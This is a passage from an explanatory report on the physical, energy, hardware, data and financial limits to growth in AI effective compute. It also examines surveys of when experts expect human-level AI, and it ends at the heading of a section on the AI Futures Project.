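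A Rubin GPU's 1.75 × 10¹⁶ is consistent with this, because that figure is for 8-bit arithmetic on special circuits that the model does not count. It shows, though, that designers can speed up AI without smaller transistors. Epoch AI also leaves out chips with several layers of transistors. Constantin expected these chips to fit at least ten times as many transistors into the same area by 2030, but each extra layer makes the heat harder to remove.

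The transistor sizes in the model are also approximate, because Epoch AI takes them from manufacturers' names for their processes. Ho and colleagues note that in a "3-nanometre" process the gates of neighbouring transistors are 48 nanometres apart, and that this distance falls only to 38 nanometres by 2037 in an industry roadmap's projections. Manufacturers may therefore nearly stop shrinking transistors while the spacing is still dozens of atoms wide.

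The remaining 4 orders of magnitude up to Landauer's limit would require a different kind of switch. One or two of them are unattainable if reliable switches need the safety margin that Ho and colleagues expect. Forethought does not count reversible computing, which could exceed the limit.

### Energy and heat on Earth

When Forethought wrote its note, data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20% of that. AI chips therefore used 0.1 to 0.3%. Forethought supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30%, and that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's total energy supply 3,000-fold:

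100 × 3,000 = 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude

The factor of 3,000 looks too high. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year and the sunlight reaching the Earth at 5.5 million exajoules a year. A 3,000-fold increase would mean turning 35% of that sunlight into useful energy, although the planet reflects about 30% of it back into space. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* (2026) that solar panels on all the world's land would supply 6,000 terawatts. This is about 330 times today's 18 terawatts, and would lower Forethought's figure from 5.5 orders of magnitude to 4.5.

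Heat may be a tighter limit than sunlight. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, including whatever a computer consumes, and the Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. From this, Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive a formula for the warming. With their values for the Earth, it becomes

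ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

Here ΔT is the warming in degrees, 288 kelvin is the Earth's average temperature, Q is the extra heat in watts per square metre, and 238 is the average sunlight absorbed, in the same units. Q is now 0.04, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases. If all the extra energy came from nuclear power, using about 80 times as much energy as today would warm the Earth by one degree, 500 times as much by 6 degrees, and 3,000 times as much by 31 degrees. Balbi and Lingam treat 6 degrees of warming as enough to risk a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and 42 degrees as enough that the planet could start to lose its water.

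Solar power adds less heat, because the sunlight would have reached the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam point out that it still adds some, because dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected, although *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar power thermodynamically safe. Even perfect panels would add 30% as much heat as a reactor with the same output, so a 3,000-fold increase in energy use would still warm the Earth by about 10 degrees. Real panels convert only part of the light, so they would have to cover more ground and cause more warming. Keeping this warming below one degree would limit energy use to at most about 270 times today's, close to Binder's figure for covering the land with panels.

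How soon waste heat becomes a limit depends on how fast energy use grows. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They take the 15% from the recent growth in AI's electricity demand but apply it to all the world's energy use from the start. World energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1964, and by their figure AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

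More efficient chips would do more computation for the same heat, so this limit does not affect the other parts of the estimate. Developers could also move computers into orbit, but cooling is difficult there because a vacuum carries no heat away. According to Zhu and Zhu, a cluster that gives off gigawatts of heat would need radiating fins several square kilometres in size.

### The Sun's output and Dyson spheres

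The last 9 orders of magnitude depend on somebody building solar collectors in space. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ exajoules a year, by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, and only one part in 2.2 billion reaches the Earth. The Sun's total output is 1.9 × 10¹³ times the world's current energy use. Including the hundredfold rise in AI's share of energy use gives about 15 orders, slightly more than the 14 that Forethought gets by adding 5 and 9, so the 32-order total does not depend on the doubtful factor of 3,000.

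Freeman Dyson proposed such a structure, now called a Dyson sphere, in 1960. A solid shell around the Sun would be unstable, so a swarm of separate collectors in orbit is more practical. Some writers on AI expect construction to start within a few years of AI research being automated. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho object in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely work out how difficult particular technologies are to build.

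Denain and Ho want researchers to define a technology precisely, state their assumptions about the AI systems (how many there are, how fast they work and what machines they control), and then calculate the time and resources needed to build it. They do not estimate how long a Dyson sphere would take. To show that such calculations can work, they cite Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. They admit that they picked successful examples. Nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, but Denain and Ho think it can still help to assume only that AI systems match the best human experts. If a billion such systems could build something in a few years, a billion better ones could too.

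The only public example they could think of is Binder's work on solar power. Today, a solar farm takes a year or more to produce as much energy as went into building it, and only then has it produced enough to build a second one. Binder designed panels with a very thin absorbing layer and a working life of only one year. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about 10 days to produce the energy used to build it. Once he includes the factories and the delays in supplying them, it could double in size every 10 days to a month.

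If the power supply doubled every 16 days, Binder's figure for that design without transport delays, it would grow from 18 terawatts to 6 petawatts in about four and a half months. The calculation assumes abundant robot labour and solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run short at around 100 terawatts, so builders would have to change the design or find new sources. Binder adds that robots and chips have longer supply chains and could grow more slowly than the power supply. Using standard data on US industry, he estimates in AI Frontiers that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year without further breakthroughs. At that pace, the same growth would take more than eight years. Neither calculation covers mining, manufacturing or launching anything in space.

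### From orders of magnitude to years

If effective compute kept growing by one order of magnitude a year, roughly its recent pace, growth of 23 orders of magnitude would take from March 2025 until 2048, and growth of 32 would take until 2057. These dates assume a constant rate and aren't a forecast, because the components of effective compute grow at very different speeds.

Software would take about 25 years to improve by 12 orders of magnitude if algorithms kept cutting the computation needed by a factor of three a year. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for GPU energy efficiency, so chips would take 58 years to improve by the 6.5 orders of magnitude up to Landauer's limit. At its average growth rate since 1964, world energy use would take about 370 years to rise 3,000-fold. If AI's electricity use grew as fast as spending on AI chips has, about 2.5-fold a year,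 its share would rise the full hundredfold in five years, and its electricity use could then grow only as fast as the energy supply. AI that speeds up research or construction could shorten all of these times.

Progress in a technology also tends to slow before it reaches a physical limit, and in some cases it stops far short. Binder notes that the best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, and that decades of engineering have barely changed this. Titanium producers are much further from their minimum, yet they still use a wasteful process because every attempt to replace it has failed. Forethought likewise warns that AI progress could slow long before it reaches physical limits, because each further improvement may take more resources than the last.

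Even with a reliable total, we would not know what AI could do. The total covers all the world's AI chips, so part of the gain could go into running more copies of a model instead of training a better one. If all 23 orders of magnitude went into training, the model's removable error would fall by 93% under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, but nobody knows what abilities that would bring.

The Earth-based total of 23 orders of magnitude of effective compute is enough for about four more steps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Forethought assumed that training compute grew as much in that step as it would between GPT-4 and a model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, which is a factor of about 5,000 by Epoch AI's figures. Four years of better algorithms, at a factor of three a year, multiply that by about 80, bringing the step to 5.6 orders of magnitude. GPT-2 tended to lapse into repetition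 after about a paragraph, as Constantin recalls, while GPT-4 did well on programming problems and the bar exam. Each further step might add more ability than that one did, or much less.

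## What could slow progress in the next ten years?

Over the next ten years, a shortage of electricity, chips, training data, fast connections between chips, or money could slow AI progress. Physical limits matter much less over that period, because they may leave room on Earth for about 23 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and developers have been using up roughly one a year.

### How fast the inputs have grown

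Genewein and colleagues estimate growth of roughly tenfold a year by multiplying yearly factors of 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for better algorithms. The factor for computation per dollar is the most secure because it has held for about six decades, whereas spending has grown 2.5-fold a year for only one decade. The factor for algorithms comes from comparing how much computation different generations of networks need to achieve the same result, such as matching the 2012 network AlexNet at recognising images. Measurements of language models are less certain, and the higher estimate of 6 for algorithms comes from a comparison across many benchmarks.

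If the trends in price and spending still held, the supply of new computing power would grow 3.75-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5). Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year if algorithms contributed a factor of 3, and 15-fold if they contributed a factor of 6. Over ten years, it would grow about 560 million-fold at the lower rate and about 580 billion-fold at the higher one.

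### A forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. This is faster than mobile phones spread at their peak (twofold a year) or solar power grew in the 2000s (1.5-fold). The largest run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so six more years would bring it to

5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

For each bottleneck, Epoch AI estimated how much one developer could obtain and how large a training run that would allow. It counted chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one NVIDIA H100.

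| Bottleneck | Available to one developer by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion fragments of text, or the equivalent | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
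| Communication delay | no more than nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. Nobody can check this before then, and leading developers rarely publish the size of their training runs. But outsiders can track chips, data centres and spending, and by late 2026 most of these had grown at least as fast as the forecast required.

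### Electric power

Epoch AI based its estimate of power on Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each GPU needed up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to save another factor of two, and training to last three times as long:

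27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

One estimate is that a frontier AI training run could need about 6 gigawatts of power. The Grand Coulee Dam, America's largest power station, can produce 6.8. Epoch AI later worked with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, on *Power demands of frontier AI training*, which estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

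The difficulty in supplying power is mostly the grid. A company can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but Epoch AI found that new plants in the United States were waiting about five years for a grid connection. Transmission lines usually take about ten years to build. The price of power matters much less. Building and running gas plants for a set of H100s would add only about 20% to the cost of the chips, and Epoch AI expected this to rise to 40% by 2030. Developers can therefore afford to build power stations next to their data centres. They can also divide a training run between sites on different grids, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra.

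Chips have become more efficient sooner than Epoch AI expected. It had allowed for an eightfold improvement by 2030, including the gain from moving to 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's 2026 design for a 100-megawatt data centre with Rubin GPUs performs about 12 times as many operations per joule as Epoch AI's figures give for H100s at 16 bits. A 300-day training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on such hardware would need 1.1 gigawatts at the peak rate, 2.8 gigawatts at 40% of that rate, and 5.5 gigawatts at 20%.

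Data centres have grown quickly too. xAI's Colossus set the record for computing power at a single site when it opened in August 2024 with over 100,000 H100s. As of June 2026, the record had doubled every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, one site would reach 20 million H100-equivalents in early 2029, roughly enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But even with Rubin GPUs, that site would draw nearly 6 gigawatts, more than Epoch AI thought any single site could get by 2030.

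Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI completed Colossus in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the typical time for a cluster of that size at one to two years, and the time for Meta's planned Hyperion site of more than 1.5 gigawatts at four to five years. Developers who have to wait that long between increases in computing power can't multiply it by ten every year or two. As of June 2026, growth in the computing power of the largest single site had not yet slowed.

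### Chips

To make an AI chip, the manufacturer joins a processor to stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. In 2024 Epoch AI expected shortages of packaging capacity and memory to limit production. Processors were less of a problem, because making the processors for 2 million H100s would have taken only about 5% of the capacity that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips, had for that generation of chip.

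Epoch AI expected that each year manufacturers would make 30 to 100% more AI chips and new chips would be 44% faster. Together, these would increase computing power 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year, so the actual growth of 2.5-fold a year is in the upper half of the range. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. In 2024, people in the industry expected NVIDIA to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s that whole year.

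Even this supply may not be enough, because developers also need chips to run their models for customers, which leaves fewer for training and experiments. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for generated text was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

For a few years, the leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's total supply grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If they started with a quarter of the total and their computing power grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it in about three years. After that, they could grow only as fast as manufacturers expanded production.

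### Dettmers and Fu on what hardware has left to give

In December 2025, Tim Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that better chips would soon stop helping. His argument is about moving data. Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let AI models run with less memory.

A chip can only compute with numbers that have reached its arithmetic circuits. Smaller transistors improve the efficiency of arithmetic much more than the efficiency of moving numbers to those circuits from further away. Over the past 20 years, the peak speed of AI servers has roughly tripled every two years. In the same interval, the speed of their memory has grown only 1.6-fold and that of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Dettmers points out that memory now takes up most of a chip's area. He writes that a designer could add far more arithmetic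 circuits, but they would sit idle.

He believes that GPUs reached their best performance for the price in about 2018. Later gains came from features that a designer can add only once, such as faster memory and numbers stored in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 saves a great deal but leaves little more to cut. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

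Dettmers also thinks that each equal step in capability takes a multiple of the resources the previous step took. While chips improved exponentially, their improvement supplied most of this increase. Once that improvement stops, developers have to spend more to get the same increase, and he estimated that they had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

Dan Fu, who works on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. State-of-the-art training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 often used only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and companies often use less than 10% when running finished models. Better software and 4-bit training could recover much of the unused speed. Fu added that the models of the time had been trained on old hardware, so nobody had yet seen what clusters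 of more than 100,000 new GPUs could produce.

Fu is right that there was slack, but it is limited. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computation by five, and halving the length of the numbers would at best double it again. Training runs that grow fourfold a year would use up this tenfold gain in about 20 months. His point about new hardware also describes a delay. Vladimir Nesov, who analyses AI scaling on internet forums, had predicted in early 2025 that the first models trained on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips would appear in 2026 and use two to four times as much computation as the models available when he wrote.

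A year later, the evidence is mostly against Dettmers, though the second year of his forecast does not end until December 2027. At the same 8-bit precision, Rubin performs about 2.6 times as many operations per joule as the Blackwell chip before it, so the gain does not come from shorter numbers. He based his claim on price, which this comparison does not measure, but chip buyers were still getting about 2.5 times as much computing power each year. On memory, Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. If data movement were cancelling the benefit of faster chips, the capacity to run agents should have grown more slowly than the capacity for arithmetic.

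The two essays differ less than their titles suggest. Dettmers thinks a true AGI would also have to do physical work, which robots learn slowly because real-world data is expensive to collect. On The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both men agreed that AI agents were already useful, and Dettmers advised listeners to use them or be left behind.

### Communication delay

A model trains on one batch of data at a time and adjusts its parameters after each batch. Adding chips lets it process a larger batch in the same time, but beyond a certain size, a larger batch teaches the model hardly any more. Further learning then requires more batches, one after another, so the time each batch takes limits how much the model can learn before its developer wants to replace it.

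Epoch AI worked this out for data centres spread across the United States on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Light takes 55 milliseconds to go round it, and each adjustment needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds:

300 days ÷ 0.11 seconds ≈ 240 million adjustments

With 60 million fragments of text in each batch, the model could learn from about 10¹⁶ fragments, enough for a run of around 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. If distance were the only limit, a run could be 300 times larger than the one forecast for 2030. The links must also carry a huge amount of data, but companies can add more fibre.

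Delays inside a data centre matter more. A model consists of layers, and each layer has to wait for the one before it. Epoch AI estimated that on servers with eight GPUs, each layer would need at least 110 microseconds per batch to do eight multiplications of large tables of numbers. Splitting the work among more GPUs eventually stops helping. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that when each GPU gets too small a piece, reading the numbers from memory takes longer than computing with them.

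Communication delay begins to limit training runs at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and probably no run in 2026 was near that size. If runs reached 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach the limit in 2032. Engineers could postpone this by using larger groups of closely linked GPUs, more direct connections between them, or models with fewer layers. The delay limits only the size of a single training run, so a developer could still train several models at once or run more copies of a finished one.

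### Training data

A larger model needs more data to make good use of its size. Under the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, the best use of a fixed amount of computation is about 20 fragments of text for every parameter. At the usual six FLOP per parameter for each fragment, a run that learns from D fragments takes

6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP

Training with four times as much computation requires only twice as much text. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion unique tokens (fragments of text), more than 30 times as many as the largest known training dataset in 2024. That would be enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 820 trillion tokens.

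Nesov cites strong evidence that training on a text three times is about as useful as having three times as much new text. Using the whole web three times would then provide enough data for nearly 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But much of the web is worthless for training. FineWeb, one large collection, leaves out about 85% of the text gathered for it. If developers filtered the whole web that heavily and used the rest three times, they would have enough for only 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Uncertainty about how much of the web is worth keeping is one reason Epoch AI's range for data is so wide.

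Pictures and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion fragments, though nobody knows how much they would improve reasoning about text. Models can also write new training data, which works best where a program can check the results, for example by testing code. Epoch AI estimated that generating this data would roughly double the computation a training run needs. If the computation used for training grows fourfold each year, that is a delay of six months.

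### Did pretraining hit a wall?

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a huge body of text. Most of the progress up to GPT-4 came from doing more pretraining. In November 2024, news reports suggested that this no longer worked. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* quotes one report that companies trying to beat GPT-4, then nearly two years old, had met delays and disappointing results. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

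*Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* repeats a prediction from that June that the next generation of models would be a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been. The reasons included the previous year's small gains, the shortage of good text, and perhaps a limit to what a model can learn from predicting words and from human ratings. The prediction did not apply to models that learn by practising against themselves.

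In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This method uses problems and automatic checks instead of human-written text, so developers can produce more training material by using more computation.

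The finished model also reasons at length before it answers. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that step-by-step reasoning helps about as much as ten times as much training, and makes each answer cost about ten times as much. A developer pays for a larger training run only once but pays for longer reasoning with every answer. Longer reasoning is therefore practical for a few very valuable problems but expensive to use on a billion simple ones.

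*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes how AI would advance slowly if the reports were right: making models and their training data larger would bring smaller and smaller gains, but progress would not stop. Nesov thought the outcome depended on reinforcement learning. He expected nothing substantially new by 2027 if it failed to scale up or to work on new kinds of task.

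The reports may have been right about pretraining, but AI as a whole kept improving. By late 2026 the best agents could finish checkable tasks that take a person about a week. Outsiders can't tell how much of this improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from larger pretraining runs, because companies increased both.

It is uncertain whether reinforcement learning can keep this up. Developers could expand it very fast because it started as a small part of training. If it used 1% as much computation as pretraining, they could increase that a hundredfold before it matched pretraining. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total computation used for training. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that developers can't scale up reinforcement learning by as much again. The essay adds that present systems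 learn very slowly and inefficiently, and that larger ones would too.

*Slowdown After 2028* cites signs that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. If so, reinforcement learning cannot take a model far beyond its pretraining, and the supply of text remains a limit. AI's solutions to open mathematical problems are evidence against the strongest form of this view, since no text contained those solutions. But a program can check a proof, and models have done less well on graphic design and research planning, where no program can grade the result. The shortage of training material may now be most serious in these areas.

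### Money

Epoch AI left money out of its calculation, although it estimated that a cluster for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In April 2025 it estimated that, if the trend continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported that Epoch AI expected companies to find the capital more easily than the power.

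So far, AI companies have found the money to expand their computing. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

Spending on computing cannot keep growing this fast for ten years. If Anthropic's spending kept growing at the same rate, it would reach an annual rate of about $2.6 trillion in late 2029 and $10 trillion one year later. The world's workers together earn about $60 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's 2024 figure. One company could spend a sixth of that on computing only if its AI did a large part of the world's work. *The case for AGI by 2030* concludes that investment and research effort cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030. By then,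 either AI will be able to speed up its own development or progress will probably slow a great deal.

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that advances like those of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. The trends that Genewein and colleagues use give a similar answer. If spending stops rising, only cheaper computation is left, and growth falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year. At 1.5-fold, a given increase takes

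ln 4 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 3.4

times as long, and six years become about 20.

Growth in effective compute would slow less, because algorithms would still improve. Effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3), so a tenfold increase would take about 18 months instead of a year. But researchers also need chips to test new algorithms, so a long freeze on spending would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

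### Slower progress or none

Training runs are unlikely to keep growing fourfold a year for the whole decade. At that rate, they would grow from 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 to 8 × 10³² in 2036, which is above every range in Epoch AI's table. New factories and power stations would raise the limits set by chips and power, but not the limit set by communication delay.

Shortages of power and chips would slow AI without stopping it, because suppliers add more of both every year. If developers got only half the computing power they wanted, they would fall six months behind a trend of fourfold growth a year. A loss of investor confidence could slow it more, and within months. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* names investor sentiment, tight regulation and supply bottlenecks as the most credible reasons for a slowdown before 2030.

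Even if progress slowed, existing AI abilities would spread as they became cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI system at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

Stopping progress would take a much larger failure. Chips are the weakest point, because a single company, TSMC, makes so many of the advanced ones. If its factories closed for years, developers could still look for better algorithms to run on their existing chips. Governments could also ban large training runs. Present methods could reach a limit where more computation no longer brings new abilities. A shortage of data could have the same effect in fields where neither a program nor a person can reliably check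 a model's work, while progress in mathematics and programming continued.

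## When do experts expect human-level AI?

Trends in power, chips and money show how fast the inputs to AI could grow, but not when AI will reach human level. Most people turn to expert forecasts for that date. Experts' central estimates range from 2027 to 2116, partly because the experts disagree and partly because they are forecasting different milestones.

### What AI researchers expect

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey, about four times as many as in 2022.

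In the best-known question, respondents estimated when machines would reach HLMI, meaning that they could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They were also to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, over which the date moved 13 years earlier. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that this had much effect on opinion. The 2023 forecast also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

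AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the group emailed researchers at 18,459 working addresses in October 2023, offering participants $50 each, and that 15% replied. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list. If the 85% who didn't reply think differently about AI's future, the results don't reflect their views. Grace and colleagues add that AI researchers know the technology but may have no particular skill at forecasting.

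The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey saw a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The 30-year figure was 75% in Müller and Bostrom's survey about ten years earlier.

### How wording moves the date

Another 774 people in the 2023 survey answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task. In 2022 the gap was 104 years, with forecasts of 2164 for every occupation and 2060 for every task.

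In all three surveys, the predicted dates for machines being able to do every task and every job were more than 60 years apart. The dates should be close together, because jobs are made up of tasks. A surgeon's job, for example, consists of tasks such as diagnosing patients, operating on them and explaining the risks, so machines that can do every task can also do the surgeon's job.

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. People who got the occupation question had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, most often in computing or mathematics. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task, or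 included the time employers would need to adopt the machines. Finally, only the task question included the instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted.

There is no good reason to treat either date as the researchers' real opinion. But Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the earlier date, 2047, gets far more publicity. A reader who knows only that date is missing the evidence for a later one.

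Respondents also gave earlier forecasts when asked for years instead of probabilities. Half of them were asked how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach given levels, and their median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. The other half were asked how likely HLMI was within given numbers of years, and their median answer was only 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years.

Grace and colleagues combined the answers within each half of the survey. Respondents who supplied years gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years (by 2040), while those who supplied probabilities gave the same chance within 34 years (by 2057). Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally to get the published date of 2047, but nobody knows which version is more accurate. Forecasts moved earlier under either version, since even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

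### The disagreement behind an average

Grace and colleagues produced a single forecast by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves year by year. Averaging can hide sharp disagreement. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by a certain year and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even.

Adamczewski found this kind of division in the answers about occupations. Asked about 2080 and 2100, one large group thought full automation was almost impossible by then, and another thought it was almost certain.

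He also combined the task and occupation questions and used the median of the curves instead of their mean. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had very little confidence that the median was the better choice, but was very confident that any summary should show how much the experts differ. For 2048, a quarter of the AI researchers put the chance of full automation at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

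Many experts do not seem to realise how far apart their forecasts are. When AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot". Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others.

### A panel of experts and superforecasters

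A more recent set of forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly questions a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI, which it defined as an AI system on sale to the public that meets two conditions:

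1. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This standard is lower than HLMI because it leaves out physical work and allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks and to cost more than a person. But it is much higher than a definition of AGI that compares AI with the median human.

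The panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. If it happened, the median expert in that group expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

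The date of 2050 is easy to misread, because it applies only if the panel does come to agree. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the experts' overall median is around 2057. This is approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately.

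The question can be settled, even though no test covers every occupation, because it asks about the panel's own later opinion. But critics have objected to questions of this kind since the panel's first survey in 2025. In that survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would later say each description best matched what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panellists would choose rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

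A share of votes differs from a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election. Similarly, a panellist could be certain that progress would not be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its wording.

Critics also complained that the "slow" description already included a lot of progress, such as AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The survey had no option for slower progress. One of the researchers replied that panellists who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match.

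The 2026 question about AGI avoids the first mistake because respondents directly estimate the probability of a majority. Their answers still give the date of an agreement, which could come years after the invention. In autumn 2026, people who had seen the same models disagreed about whether AGI existed, so a panel could remain divided for a long time over a system that met the definition.

The institute also asked about a more measurable milestone, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would reach the same success rate on tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had already measured that success rate on tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes before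 the survey closed.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

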